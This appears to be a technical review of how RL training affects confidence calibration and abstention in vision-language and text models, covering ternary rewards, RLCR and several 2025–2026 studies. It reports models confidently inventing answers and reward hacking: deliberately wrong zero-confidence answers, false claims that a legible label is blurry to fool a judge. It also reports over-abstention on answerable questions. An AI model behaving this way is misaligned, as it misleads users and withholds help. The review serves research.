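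The best evidence that training raises confidence comes from text-only models. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that during GRPO, Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A measure that isolates overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The medical VLMs' confidence also clustered near the maximum. However, Xuan and colleagues cite a study of text models in which RL-based reasoning improved calibration.

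Their own results include two versions of the open model Kimi-VL, one tuned to follow instructions and one trained to reason. The reasoning version had a lower ECE in five of seven comparisons and a higher one in two. Most of these changes follow accuracy:

| Test | Accuracy, instruct → reasoning | ECE, instruct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university exam questions) | 38.7% → 45.2% | 0.492 → 0.433 |
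| VideoMMMU, comprehension | 41.7% → 55.1% | 0.488 → 0.371 |
| VideoMMMU, perception | 72.3% → 62.0% | 0.203 → 0.343 |
| MathVision | 28.3% → 30.5% | 0.612 → 0.598 |

On MMMU-Pro, accuracy rose by 6.5 points and ECE fell by 5.9 points. If both versions were overconfident at every confidence level, their average stated confidence was almost the same, at about 88%. Xuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning-focused training can help a model assess its own uncertainty, but a model that only became more accurate, without getting better at assessing its uncertainty, would produce nearly the same numbers. The two versions also differ in more than RL, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RL.

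Two of OpenAI's reasoning models provide better evidence against blaming RL in general. On MathVision, o1 got 51% right with an ECE of 0.447, while the later o3 got 56% right with an ECE of 0.111. The 5-point difference in accuracy is too small to explain that gap, so o3 must have stated much lower confidence. Xuan and colleagues credit its ability to use images within its reasoning. Its training may also have included a reward for accurate confidence, but OpenAI hasn't published the details of how it trained either model. Both models are also well over a year old. Still, the result shows that a model can state fairly sensible confidence after extensive reasoning training.

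A developer can separate the effects of higher accuracy and lower confidence by reporting average stated confidence next to ECE. If confidence stays at 90% while accuracy rises from 50% to 65%, ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.25 only because the model got more answers right. AUROC also helps, since higher accuracy alone doesn't raise it.

### Confidence when the image is damaged

A model that can't see an image well ought to be less sure of its answer. In *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026) tested this after plain RL ("vanilla RL" in the paper), the baseline for their method, which trains confidence directly. They trained three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO and tested them on six sets of multiple-choice questions, using both clean images and images corrupted with noise, fog, warping, heavy compression and similar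 effects. The table compares results on clean images with those at the three highest of five levels of corruption.

| Model after plain RL | Accuracy, clean → severe | ECE, clean → severe | Brier score, clean → severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 43.7% → 43.6% | 0.354 → 0.364 | 0.384 → 0.388 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.7% → 50.0% | 0.319 → 0.342 | 0.341 → 0.359 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.0% → 61.8% | 0.323 → 0.340 | 0.335 → 0.352 |

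All three models were badly overconfident even with clean images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's Brier score is almost exactly what it would have got by stating 95% confidence for every question, which suggests that its confidence, like that of the medical models, carried very little information about which answers were right. Cui and colleagues don't report results for the models before RL, so these figures show that models are overconfident after plain RL but can't show whether RL caused it.

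Corrupting the images raised average ECE by only 0.01 to 0.02, although Cui and colleagues say that the mismatch between confidence and accuracy becomes especially severe under corruption. One reason for the small change is that accuracy fell by less than 3 points for every model, and by only 0.1 for InternVL. Either the corrupted images still showed what the models needed, or the models could answer many of the questions from the text alone. In both cases, a well-calibrated model's confidence should barely fall. A test of missing evidence has to remove enough of the image to make the question unanswerable.

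### Answer probabilities as a substitute

Some testers measure confidence by the probability the model assigned to its answer instead of the number it stated. This measure can also be useless before any RL. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave its answers to 2,000 ordinary questions about photos an average probability of 0.999, but got only 55.6% right. The paper suggests that the short answers may partly explain such extreme values, but a developer who set a threshold at 0.9 would still have accepted every error.

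Reasoning first also made answer probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones across four datasets in *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026), even where accuracy improved. The paper gives the example of a model that measures something as 3 inches when the right answer is 2. Once its reasoning has settled on 3, the model is almost certain to write 3 as its answer, so the high probability shows only that the answer matches the reasoning. The effect was stronger in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons without being prompted to, than in the instruct version when it was prompted to reason.

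Welch and colleagues measured self-reported confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct, and the results were mixed. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained a good measure of confidence. A tester who compares answer probabilities before and after RL may therefore be measuring little more than whether the model now reasons before it answers. The comparison is fairer if both versions reason and the tester samples several answers from each.

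### Unanswerable questions need their own figures

All the before-and-after results so far come from answerable questions. A model can be perfectly calibrated on these and still be severely overconfident on unanswerable ones, such as the question about the milk's expiry date.

Suppose a test has 90 answerable questions and 10 unanswerable ones, and the model answers all 100 with a stated confidence of 80%. It gets 72 of the answerable ones right, which is 80%, and all the unanswerable ones wrong, because no date or cat breed it could name would be correct. Its overall ECE is only 0.08, which would look very good next to any plain-RL figure in this section, but its ECE on the unanswerable questions alone is 0.80.

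Every answer to an unanswerable question is wrong, so ECE on these questions equals the average stated confidence and should be close to zero. AUROC is undefined within the unanswerable set because that set has no correct answers, but a tester can calculate how often a correct answer to an answerable question gets higher confidence than an invented answer to an unanswerable one.

Xiao and colleagues come closest to this test. They removed the images from visual mathematics problems in DynaMath, and the average confidence of the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 0.93 to 0.70. The model evidently detected that something was missing, but its confidence was still high. They report the same measurements for two models trained to state accurate confidence, but not for plain RL, so the result doesn't show whether an outcome reward would raise or lower that confidence. A missing image is also easier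 to detect than a missing detail within an image, such as the date on a carton when that side faces the wall.

Abstentions complicate the comparison further, because a reply of "I can't see the date" contains no answer to be confident about. Suppose that before RL a model abstains on 20 of 100 questions, answers the other 80 with 90% confidence, and gets 60 right. Its accuracy on those 80 is 75%, so its ECE is 0.15. After RL it answers all 100, still with 90% confidence, and gets the same 60 right, so its ECE doubles to 0.30. Comparing the two versions on only the 80 questions that both answered would show no change in calibration, which means the increase comes from the 20 questions on which the model stopped abstaining.

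## Designing a reward that pays for abstaining

An outcome reward gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer, and the obvious fix is to score abstentions higher. A ternary reward does this by giving 1 for a correct answer, $r$ for an abstention and $-L$ for a wrong answer, where $-L < r < 1$.

If the model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for answering is $p - (1 - p)L$. Answering pays when this exceeds $r$, which means

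$$p > \frac{L + r}{1 + L}$$

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold that the reward sets. For example:

| Correct | Abstains | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −10 | 91% |

The first row is the ordinary outcome reward. A developer could accept a threshold of 25% for a model that names the colours of mugs, but might want 91% for one that reads medicine labels.

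The threshold also equals the abstention reward after rescaling the rewards so that a wrong answer gets 0 and a correct answer gets 1. Rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer therefore set the same threshold as rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. GRPO standardizes rewards within each group, so these two sets of rewards also produce identical advantages. Under GRPO, a larger $L$ only moves the abstention reward closer to the reward for a correct answer on the rescaled range.

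Take the group of eight rollouts on the unreadable clock again, with two lucky guesses, four wrong ones and two abstentions. With rewards of 1, −1 and 0, the mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.83:

| Rollouts | Reward each | Advantage each | Advantage with an outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct guesses | 1 | +1.51 | +1.73 |
| 4 wrong guesses | −1 | −0.90 | −0.58 |
| 2 abstentions | 0 | +0.30 | −0.58 |

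The update still reinforces the lucky guesses, but the six guesses now have a combined advantage of −0.60, so training makes guessing less likely overall. If four of the guesses had been right and two wrong, the abstentions would have had an advantage of −0.30. An abstention has a positive advantage exactly when the share of correct answers among the guesses is below the threshold.

This reward needs no labels marking which questions are unanswerable. If no reply can match the answer key for the milk question, every invented date scores −1 and every abstention scores 0. The reward doesn't fix spurious answer keys, though.

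### Ternary rewards in text models

The fullest tests of ternary rewards used text-only models. Mohamadi and colleagues, who call their version Reinforced Hesitation, trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles. Abstaining earned 0, and the penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0 to 20 across the copies. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from about 15% to below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the harder puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones. With a penalty of 20, which sets a confidence threshold of about 95% for answering, the model abstained on everything.

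The run with a penalty of 10 would also have looked like a failure if it had been stopped early. At around step 80, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles, but by step 300 this had fallen to about 10%.

The trade-off was less severe on competition mathematics. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut a 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but abstention rose from almost nothing to 34%. With a penalty of 1, the model got 6.25% wrong and 87.6% right, only about a point less than with no penalty.

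A single model that adjusts its caution to a penalty stated in the prompt would be more convenient than a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. Stating the penalty had even less effect on models that weren't trained to respond to it. Eleven frontier models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when the prompt set the penalty as high as 100. For now, a developer probably has to choose the penalty before training.

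Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the penalty at 1 and varied the abstention reward instead. They trained two text models on multiple-choice medical questions. Before training, and with no option to abstain, Granite-3.3-2B got 47% right and Qwen-3-4B got 68%. Each cell for a model gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training:

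| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The threshold explains much of this. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones should answer everything if its accuracy is above the threshold and abstain on everything if it is below. Granite's accuracy was 47%, and its abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% when the threshold rose from 37.5% to 50%. Qwen's accuracy was above every threshold in the table, and its abstentions look selective. With a reward of 0.3, 82% of the answers it gave were right. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

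It therefore helps to measure a model's accuracy on the training questions before choosing a reward. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got only 25% of the MathVision problems right in the confidence tests described earlier. On problems that hard, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 would favour abstaining on nearly everything, unless the model could pick out the ones it solves.

Wei and colleagues used those rewards in TruthRL. They tested them on the same four sets of factual questions on which their binary reward eliminated abstention. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its correct answers barely changed, from 32.1% to 31.0%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's correct answers fell more, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

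They also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 and concluded that 0 works best. On one of the sets, when given retrieved documents, Llama abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of questions as the reward rose from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5, and got 27%, 19% and 16% wrong. But they measured success as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which counts an abstention as 0, so a reward of 0 was always likely to score best. A developer who considers an error five times as bad as an abstention would need to score the models with a measure that reflects this.

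Mohamadi and colleagues also suggest asking a model again when it abstains, since another attempt may succeed. Allowing up to 64 attempts raised one model's accuracy on the logic puzzles from 77.5% to 92.5%, but all those puzzles have solutions. On the unanswerable milk question, a model that abstains on 90% of attempts would produce an invented date within 64 attempts 99.9% of the time.

### How GRPO can make a model abstain on everything

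The threshold describes which response earns more on average, but GRPO doesn't exactly follow average reward, because it standardizes rewards within each group. Suppose six rollouts on a hard question are wrong and two abstain. If a wrong answer earns −1, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 whether abstaining earns 0.5, 0 or −0.99, so lowering the abstention reward within this range has no effect on such a group.

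*KARL*, a text-only study, found that such groups dominate how a model learns to abstain, and calls the result an "abstention trap". GRPO pushes the model to abstain on many questions that it fails early in training but could later learn to answer. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and a small batch of 64, the model ended up abstaining on every question. All its rollouts then scored the same, so learning stopped.

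KARL addresses this by checking each group of responses for a correct answer. If it finds one, it treats the question as solvable and scores abstentions −1, the same as wrong answers. Otherwise, abstentions score +1. To further delay abstention, the first stage of training uses a plain binary reward for half the questions. On factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained this way gave 43% correct answers and 17% wrong ones, compared with 35% and 12% with the fixed ternary reward. When the first stage used only the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining and never started again.

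This check would suit free-form visual questions better than multiple-choice ones. If a question about an unreadable clock offers only four times to choose from, most groups contain a lucky guess, so KARL would usually class the question as solvable and penalize the abstentions. Requiring a minimum share of correct answers, instead of just one, would reduce the problem.

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also adjust the abstention reward based on how the group performed, treating the rollouts as a sign of the model's confidence. Their text model beat one trained with a fixed ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, so the adjustment isn't a clear improvement everywhere.

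A simpler safeguard is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference copy. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a moderate penalty helped Qwen3-8B, again without images, keep its original accuracy while learning to abstain. It abstained on 55.2% of one set of factual questions and 27.5% of a harder science set, mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. The penalty protected correct answers because keeping them required no change in behaviour.

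### Rewarding abstention only on unanswerable questions

A developer who has labels for unanswerable questions can use a different reward, as Song and colleagues did in the Hallucination Tax study. The model receives a reward of 1 only for answering an answerable question correctly or abstaining on an unanswerable one.

The model doesn't see the labels, so it has to judge from the input. Let $u$ be the probability that a question is unanswerable, given what the model can detect, and $q$ its accuracy on answerable questions like this one. Answering earns $(1 - u)q$ on average and abstaining earns $u$, so abstaining pays when

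$$u > \frac{q}{1 + q}$$

A model that gets 90% of answerable questions right should abstain only when $u$, the probability that the question is unanswerable, is above 47%, while a model that gets 10% right should abstain once $u$ is above 9%. The reward therefore encourages abstention on hard questions, even though it gives no credit for abstaining on a question that has an answer.

The reward can also cause over-abstention. If a model can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, $u$ is the share of unanswerable questions in the training data. At 40% accuracy, the threshold is 29%, so the model maximizes its reward by abstaining on everything if that share is 30%, and by answering everything if it is 10%. A larger share also pushes a model that can partly tell the questions apart toward abstaining, because it raises $u$ for every doubtful question. The model may continue to over-abstain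 in use, even if only 1% of real users' questions are unanswerable.

In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in text-only training on mathematics problems, some with a missing premise. Their score for missing-premise problems gives credit for several sensible responses, including abstention. The school mathematics problems in GSM8K and the competition problems in AIME all have answers.

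| Share of training problems with a missing premise | Missing-premise score | GSM8K accuracy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% | 52.6% |

Raising the share from 10% to 30% lowered accuracy by about 2 points on each test, and raising it from 30% to 50% lowered it by another 8. They chose 30%. The right share for a VLM could differ, since it depends on the model's accuracy and on how easily it can detect that something is missing.

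A penalty for abstaining on answerable questions also limits over-abstention. If the penalty is $m$, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only when $u$ exceeds $(q + m)/(1 + q + m)$. For a model with 50% accuracy, a penalty of 1 raises this threshold from 33% to 60%.

Liang and colleagues tested this penalty when they trained Abstain-R1, their 3-billion-parameter text model:

| Version | Abstention recall | Answerable questions: abstains | Answerable questions: correct |
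|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| No penalty | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 63.9% | 22.8% | 57.1% |
| Penalty of 1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

Without the penalty, the model abstained on over a third of the answerable questions. A penalty of either size prevented most of these abstentions. The larger penalty should have lowered abstention recall further, so the small rise from 63.9% to 68.1% is probably noise.

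Liang and colleagues say Abstain-R1 preserves performance on answerable questions, and it did improve on the model they started with. But a version they trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, 10 points more than Abstain-R1, though its abstention recall was only 4.4%.

Abstain-R1's reward gives 0 for a wrong answer to an answerable question and −1 for abstaining on one. A VLM trained this way would learn to report that the date on the milk is out of view, but as a side effect it would also learn to guess the time on a visible clock it can't read.

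A developer who wants abstention in both cases could combine the two designs, with a ternary reward on answerable questions and a full reward for abstaining on unanswerable ones. In a similar experiment, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question, treated the question as beyond the model's knowledge if all 256 were wrong, and gave +1 for abstaining on it. This did slightly worse than the plain ternary reward, which they attribute to labels becoming outdated as the model learned. Labels for missing visual evidence don't have that problem, because evidence missing from an image stays missing however much the model improves. The combination may therefore work better for visual questions.

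### Rewarding a useful explanation

If "I don't know" earns the full reward, training doesn't encourage the model to say anything more specific. The model may then give a generic refusal that leaves the user unsure whether to photograph another side of the object, take a sharper photo or give up.

Abstain-R1 gets a reward of 0.3 for abstaining on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 if it correctly states what is missing, which a separate 3-billion-parameter model checks against a reference. Splitting the reward makes the model more careful about abstaining when it can't say what is missing. Suppose it answers 50% of answerable questions correctly and gets a penalty of 1 for abstaining on one. If it can name the missing fact, it should abstain when $u$, the probability that the question is unanswerable, is above 60%. If it can only say "I don't know", it should abstain only when $u$ is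 above 83%.

The trained model gave a correct explanation for 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 0.6%. The reward for explanations added little to this gain, since the figure was still 50.2% without it. Fine-tuning on written examples before RL mattered far more. Without that stage, the model abstained on 65.1% of the unanswerable questions but gave a correct explanation for only 8.5%.

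Tong and colleagues' method, ACA-RL, goes further and ranks five responses to a problem with a missing premise:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | 1.0 |
| Gives an answer in terms of the unknown, such as a formula | 0.6 |
| Abstains | 0.3 |
| States an assumption and gives a definite answer | −0.3 |
| Silently invents the missing fact | −1.0 |

For the milk question, this ranking would give the top reward to "Could you turn the carton around?" It would be wrong for the question about the cat's breed, where a VLM version would need to reward correcting the premise. RC-GRPO and JBA-GRPO, covered in a later section, aim to do this.

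On a benchmark of 274 missing-premise problems, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 after ACA-RL, 48.7 after training that rewarded only "I don't know", and 8.7 after RL on complete problems alone. ACA-RL's 3-point lead over the "I don't know" reward is hard to interpret because the benchmark uses the same ranking as the training reward. On two outside sets of unanswerable problems, the "I don't know" model abstained more often than the ACA-RL model, with rates of 95.2% and 91.3% on one of the sets.

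### When there are no abstentions to reinforce

None of these rewards can reinforce an abstention that never occurs. If a model abstains in 2% of its rollouts, 85% of groups of eight contain no abstention. With groups of 16, 72% still contain none.

Jha and colleagues encountered this problem on open-ended mathematics. When allowed to say "I don't know", Granite-3.3-2B did so on 0.03% of problems. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it answered 66% correctly and 34% incorrectly, and never abstained.

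Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", before applying RL at a reward of −0.5. The model abstained on 39% of problems, but its wrong answers fell only from 34% to 26%, while its correct answers fell from 66% to 35%. Random examples don't teach a model when to say "I don't know". Using that label for the problems the original model got wrong worked even worse, with 21% correct and 34% wrong, though it should have been better. They think this method put too many abstentions into the examples, and suggest limiting them to 20–30%.

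A prompt that explicitly allows abstention may be enough to get a VLM started. Instructions to refuse when evidence is lacking had a large effect on the open VLMs that Suresh and colleagues tested. If the prompt isn't enough, a sensible next step is a small set of examples that pair each abstention with a correct reason, as in Abstain-R1. In either case, the developer should check how many groups contain an abstention before starting a long training run.

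### SAVOR, a visual case

Much less evidence comes from VLMs. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOR*, trained two open VLMs, InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, to answer with a stated confidence and to say "I am not sure." when the evidence is weak. Fine-tuning on 50,000 examples first taught the output format. GRPO followed on about 100,000 prompts, mostly from ordinary visual question-answering datasets, with eight rollouts each. The reward adds up five terms:

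| Term | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one | 1 |
| Calibration | Minus the squared gap between confidence and outcome, plus a bonus if the group's ECE has fallen | 1 |
| Abstention | +0.5 if the group mostly fails, −0.3 if the question is answerable | 0.5 |
| Visual claims | Minus the squared error of the confidence attached to each object, count or other detail | 0.2 |
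| Length | Minus the answer's length as a fraction of the maximum | 0.05 |

The calibration term is a form of Brier-score reward, which the next section explains. The abstention term uses no labels. A group "mostly fails" if most of its rollouts are incorrect and its accuracy is below 40%.

Suppose two of eight rollouts read the clock correctly. Group accuracy is 25%, so an abstention earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A wrong time stated with 90% confidence loses 0.81, but one stated with 10% confidence loses only 0.01. The reward therefore discourages confident errors more than it encourages abstention.

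The reward still sets a confidence threshold, which is effectively the 40% cutoff for group accuracy. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right and states exactly that confidence, answering earns $p - p(1 - p) = p^2$ on average, ignoring the smaller terms. Below 40% accuracy, that is at most 0.16, so abstaining earns more. Above 40%, abstaining incurs a 0.15 penalty, so answering earns more.

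If a reimplementation counts abstentions as incorrect in the group's accuracy, over-abstention can reinforce itself. For example, a model that abstains on three of eight rollouts and answers three of the other five correctly has a group accuracy of 3/8, or 37.5%. The reward then encourages more abstention, even though the model usually gets the question right when it answers. Calculating accuracy only over the rollouts with an answer avoids this.

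The ECE bonus, as Ding and colleagues define it, is the same for every rollout in a group. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the bonus cancels out and can't affect training. Yet they report that removing it raised ECE from 0.085 to 0.139. Either their code differs from their formula or something else caused the change.

Retraining InternVL3-8B without the abstention term lowered its score on MMHal-Bench, a test of hallucination in open-ended answers, from 4.85 to 4.35 out of 6. The other scores hardly changed. The paper attributes the drop to the many MMHal-Bench questions whose right answer is "unknown". If so, the drop would be the best sign that the term works.

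But Ding and colleagues don't report abstention recall or answerable recall, so it isn't clear how often either version abstained or whether it did so on the right questions. Both versions could also abstain without being trained to, because when the stated confidence is below 0.5, the system crops the image to the region the model attended to most, asks again, and outputs "I am not sure." if confidence is still low.

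SAVOR also reports that InternVL3-8B's ECE on HallusionBench rose from 0.192 to 0.288 after plain GRPO, and its AUROC fell from 0.621 to 0.565. With the full SAVOR reward, ECE was 0.094 and AUROC was 0.845. Taken at face value, the plain GRPO results are stronger evidence that plain RL makes a VLM overconfident than the results from the two small medical models.

The figures are inconsistent, though. SAVOR got 68.7% of the HallusionBench questions right, so 31.3% were wrong. Ding and colleagues report an error rate of 9.4% after setting aside the least confident tenth of the answers, but even if every answer in that tenth were wrong, about 24% of the rest would be wrong too. On the adversarial questions of POPE, a yes-or-no test of which objects an image shows, plain GRPO's scores imply that at most about 12% of its answers were wrong, so overconfidence can't account for an ECE of 0.272.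 SAVOR's reward is worth trying, but the reported size of these improvements is unreliable.

### HumblePRM and the problem of judges

*HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) measures abstention in VLMs and trains them to abstain on images that have both a harmless and a dangerous interpretation, such as a pile of unmarked capsules that could be vitamins or illegal drugs. The user asks a practical question, such as how to store the capsules, so a confident answer could do harm.

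The VLM describes the image, judges whether the description is enough to act on, and then replies. A reward model with 0.8 billion parameters marks each step as right or wrong. For comparison, Reddy and colleagues trained a second reward model on the same examples to mark only the final reply. Unlike an ordinary outcome reward, this second model was trained on examples that count abstention as the correct reply to an ambiguous image. Only the first model can also lower the VLM's reward for a bad description or an unjustified judgment.

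GPT-5.4 scored the VLMs' replies to 931 ambiguous image-and-question pairs using two rubrics. For the first, it judged whether the VLM acted on a clear verdict or declined because of the ambiguity. For the second, it judged whether the VLM helped, abstained because of the ambiguity, or failed to answer for another reason.

| Model and training | Abstains on ambiguous images, first rubric | Abstains on ambiguous images, second rubric | Abstains on clear, safe images |
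|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B, none | 48.7% | 21.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, final reply rewarded | 48.3% | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, each step rewarded | 61.6% | 91.1% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, none | 59.0% | 12.1% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, final reply rewarded | 55.4% | 28.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, each step rewarded | 63.6% | 38.8% | 1.8% |

Rewarding each step gave better results on both models under both rubrics. For Qwen, it also caused less over-abstention than rewarding only the final reply, so the gain didn't come just from refusing more often.

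The two rubrics give different results on almost everything else. Rewarding Qwen's final reply made no difference to abstention under the first rubric but more than tripled it under the second. Reddy and colleagues warn that the two sets of rates aren't comparable, but both are supposed to measure whether the model declined because the image was ambiguous. They didn't check the judgments against human ones, and GPT-5.4 also helped select the ambiguous images. Each result comes from a single training run. Both trained versions were fine-tuned on 1,000 examples before RL, and without results from that stage, it isn't clear how much of the change came from RL.

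An unreliable judge does more damage in training than in testing, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge accepts. Liang and colleagues used a deliberately strict judge for training, to make it harder to exploit, and a different, stronger one for the final test. A VLM can also exploit the reward by claiming that a legible label is too blurry to read. HumblePRM's training data include false claims of this kind, such as a description that wrongly calls the uniforms in a baseball photo blurry, and label them as false. A developer can test for this behavior by asking the same question about two photos of the milk carton, one with the date facing the wall and one with it facing the camera.

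## Training or reading out a confidence score

A ternary reward sets a model's level of caution during training, so a developer who later wants a more cautious model has to train it again. Alternatively, the developer can let the model answer, get a calibrated probability that the answer is correct, and use it to decide which answers to show. The model can learn to state that probability during reasoning RL, or a separate classifier can estimate it from the model's internal activations.

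### The RLCR reward

The usual starting point is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani, Puri and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The $z$ on its own is the ordinary outcome reward, and the squared part is the Brier score of that one answer. For the kitchen clock, the rewards look like this:

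| Reading of the clock | Stated confidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 95% | 1.00 |
| Right | 20% | 0.36 |
| Wrong | 20% | −0.04 |
| Wrong | 95% | −0.90 |

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p\left[1 - (1 - c)^2\right] - (1 - p)c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c - p)^2$$

The last term disappears when $c = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so stating the true probability is optimal and earns $p^2$ on average. A model that reads clocks correctly 60% of the time earns 0.36 by saying 60% and only about 0.24 by saying 95%. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely.

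Unlike an outcome reward, RLCR can provide a training signal even when every rollout is wrong. Suppose a photo doesn't show the milk's expiry date, and all eight rollouts invent one, six with 90% confidence and two with 10%. The rollouts with 90% confidence earn −0.81 and those with 10% earn −0.01, so GRPO gives them advantages of −0.58 and +1.73, and low confidence becomes more likely. But if the answer key has no entry for "I can't see the date", that reply at 10% confidence also earns −0.01. RLCR can therefore train a model to report low confidence in an invented date while it keeps inventing dates. This training also requires unanswerable questions in the data, and the VLM studies below trained on ordinary questions with answers.

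The weight on the calibration term matters a lot. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that too heavy a weight pays a model to be wrong on purpose. With a weight of $k$, an honest answer earns $p - kp(1 - p)$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0. The deliberate error pays whenever

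$$p < 1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

That never happens with RLCR's weight of 1, but with a weight of 2 it happens on every question the model would get right less than half the time.

Tan and colleagues tested this on text models. They gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct questions to answer from source passages and removed two of the passages at random, so some questions lost evidence they needed. Compared with a plain correctness reward, a weight of 2 cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. A weight of 1 left both almost unchanged. On one mathematics dataset, the weight of 2 reduced accuracy to zero, and on another it made no visible difference. Models trained with rewards of this kind sometimes just wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

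If the goal is abstention, "Unknown" is an acceptable response to a hard question. A weight of 2 works much like a ternary reward with a 50% threshold, except that a nonsense answer with zero confidence gets the same reward as "Unknown".

*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that a model collapsed completely on a toy task when a logarithmic penalty replaced the squared one. The model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, which produced an ECE of 0.00 and an accuracy of 0%. With the squared penalty, it reached 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. A model can therefore have a low ECE even when its accuracy is poor, so the two are best read together.

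### Turning a score into an abstention

A reply of "14 March, confidence 10%" still gives the user a made-up date. To turn a low score into an abstention, someone has to set a cut-off below which the system withholds the answer.

If the confidence score is well calibrated, the threshold formula for ternary rewards also gives the cut-off for abstaining. The developer can change the cut-off at any time, or use different cut-offs for different kinds of question, with the same model.

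Most models aren't very well calibrated, so the developer has to try several confidence cut-offs on a labelled set and record abstention recall, answerable recall and wrong answers at each. The set needs both hard and unanswerable questions, because a cut-off that catches most errors on hard questions, such as misread clocks, might miss most made-up answers to unanswerable ones, such as invented dates.

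None of this works if the score hardly varies. Xie and colleagues found that the stated confidence of their RLCR-trained models took only two values, 0 and 100%. Any cut-off between them gives the same result, so a developer can't use it to adjust how often the model abstains.

Developers also have to choose what the confidence score means when evidence is missing. A model could say "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or speculate with confidence near 0. Tan and colleagues leave open which is better. For a VLM, the explicit statement seems more useful, because with a confidence cut-off, a hidden date and an absent cat would both produce the same "I'm not sure". But the answer key then has to accept the explicit statement as correct, which again requires labelled unanswerable questions.

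### VL-Calibration

A VLM can misread a diagram and then reason flawlessly from the wrong reading, or read it correctly and slip in the algebra. Xiao and colleagues argue that a single confidence score mixes up these two kinds of error. Their method, VL-Calibration, trains a separate score for each:

1. The model describes the image, reasons from its description, answers, and rates its visual confidence and its reasoning confidence from 0 to 10.
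2. The harmonic mean combines the two ratings into one. It stays close to the lower rating, so 2 and 9 give 3.3, where an ordinary average would give 5.5.
3. The training code masks 80% of the image at random and measures how much this changes the probabilities of the words in the model's own description. If they hardly change, the description probably came from the model's expectations.
4. The code also measures the entropy of those words, meaning how widely the model spread its probability over alternatives. High entropy suggests that the model was torn between several readings.
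5. A large change under masking and a low entropy together give a high visual certainty score. The code rescales this score within each training batch to lie between 0 and 1.
6. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus twice the squared gap between combined confidence and correctness, minus 0.4 times the squared gap between visual confidence and visual certainty.

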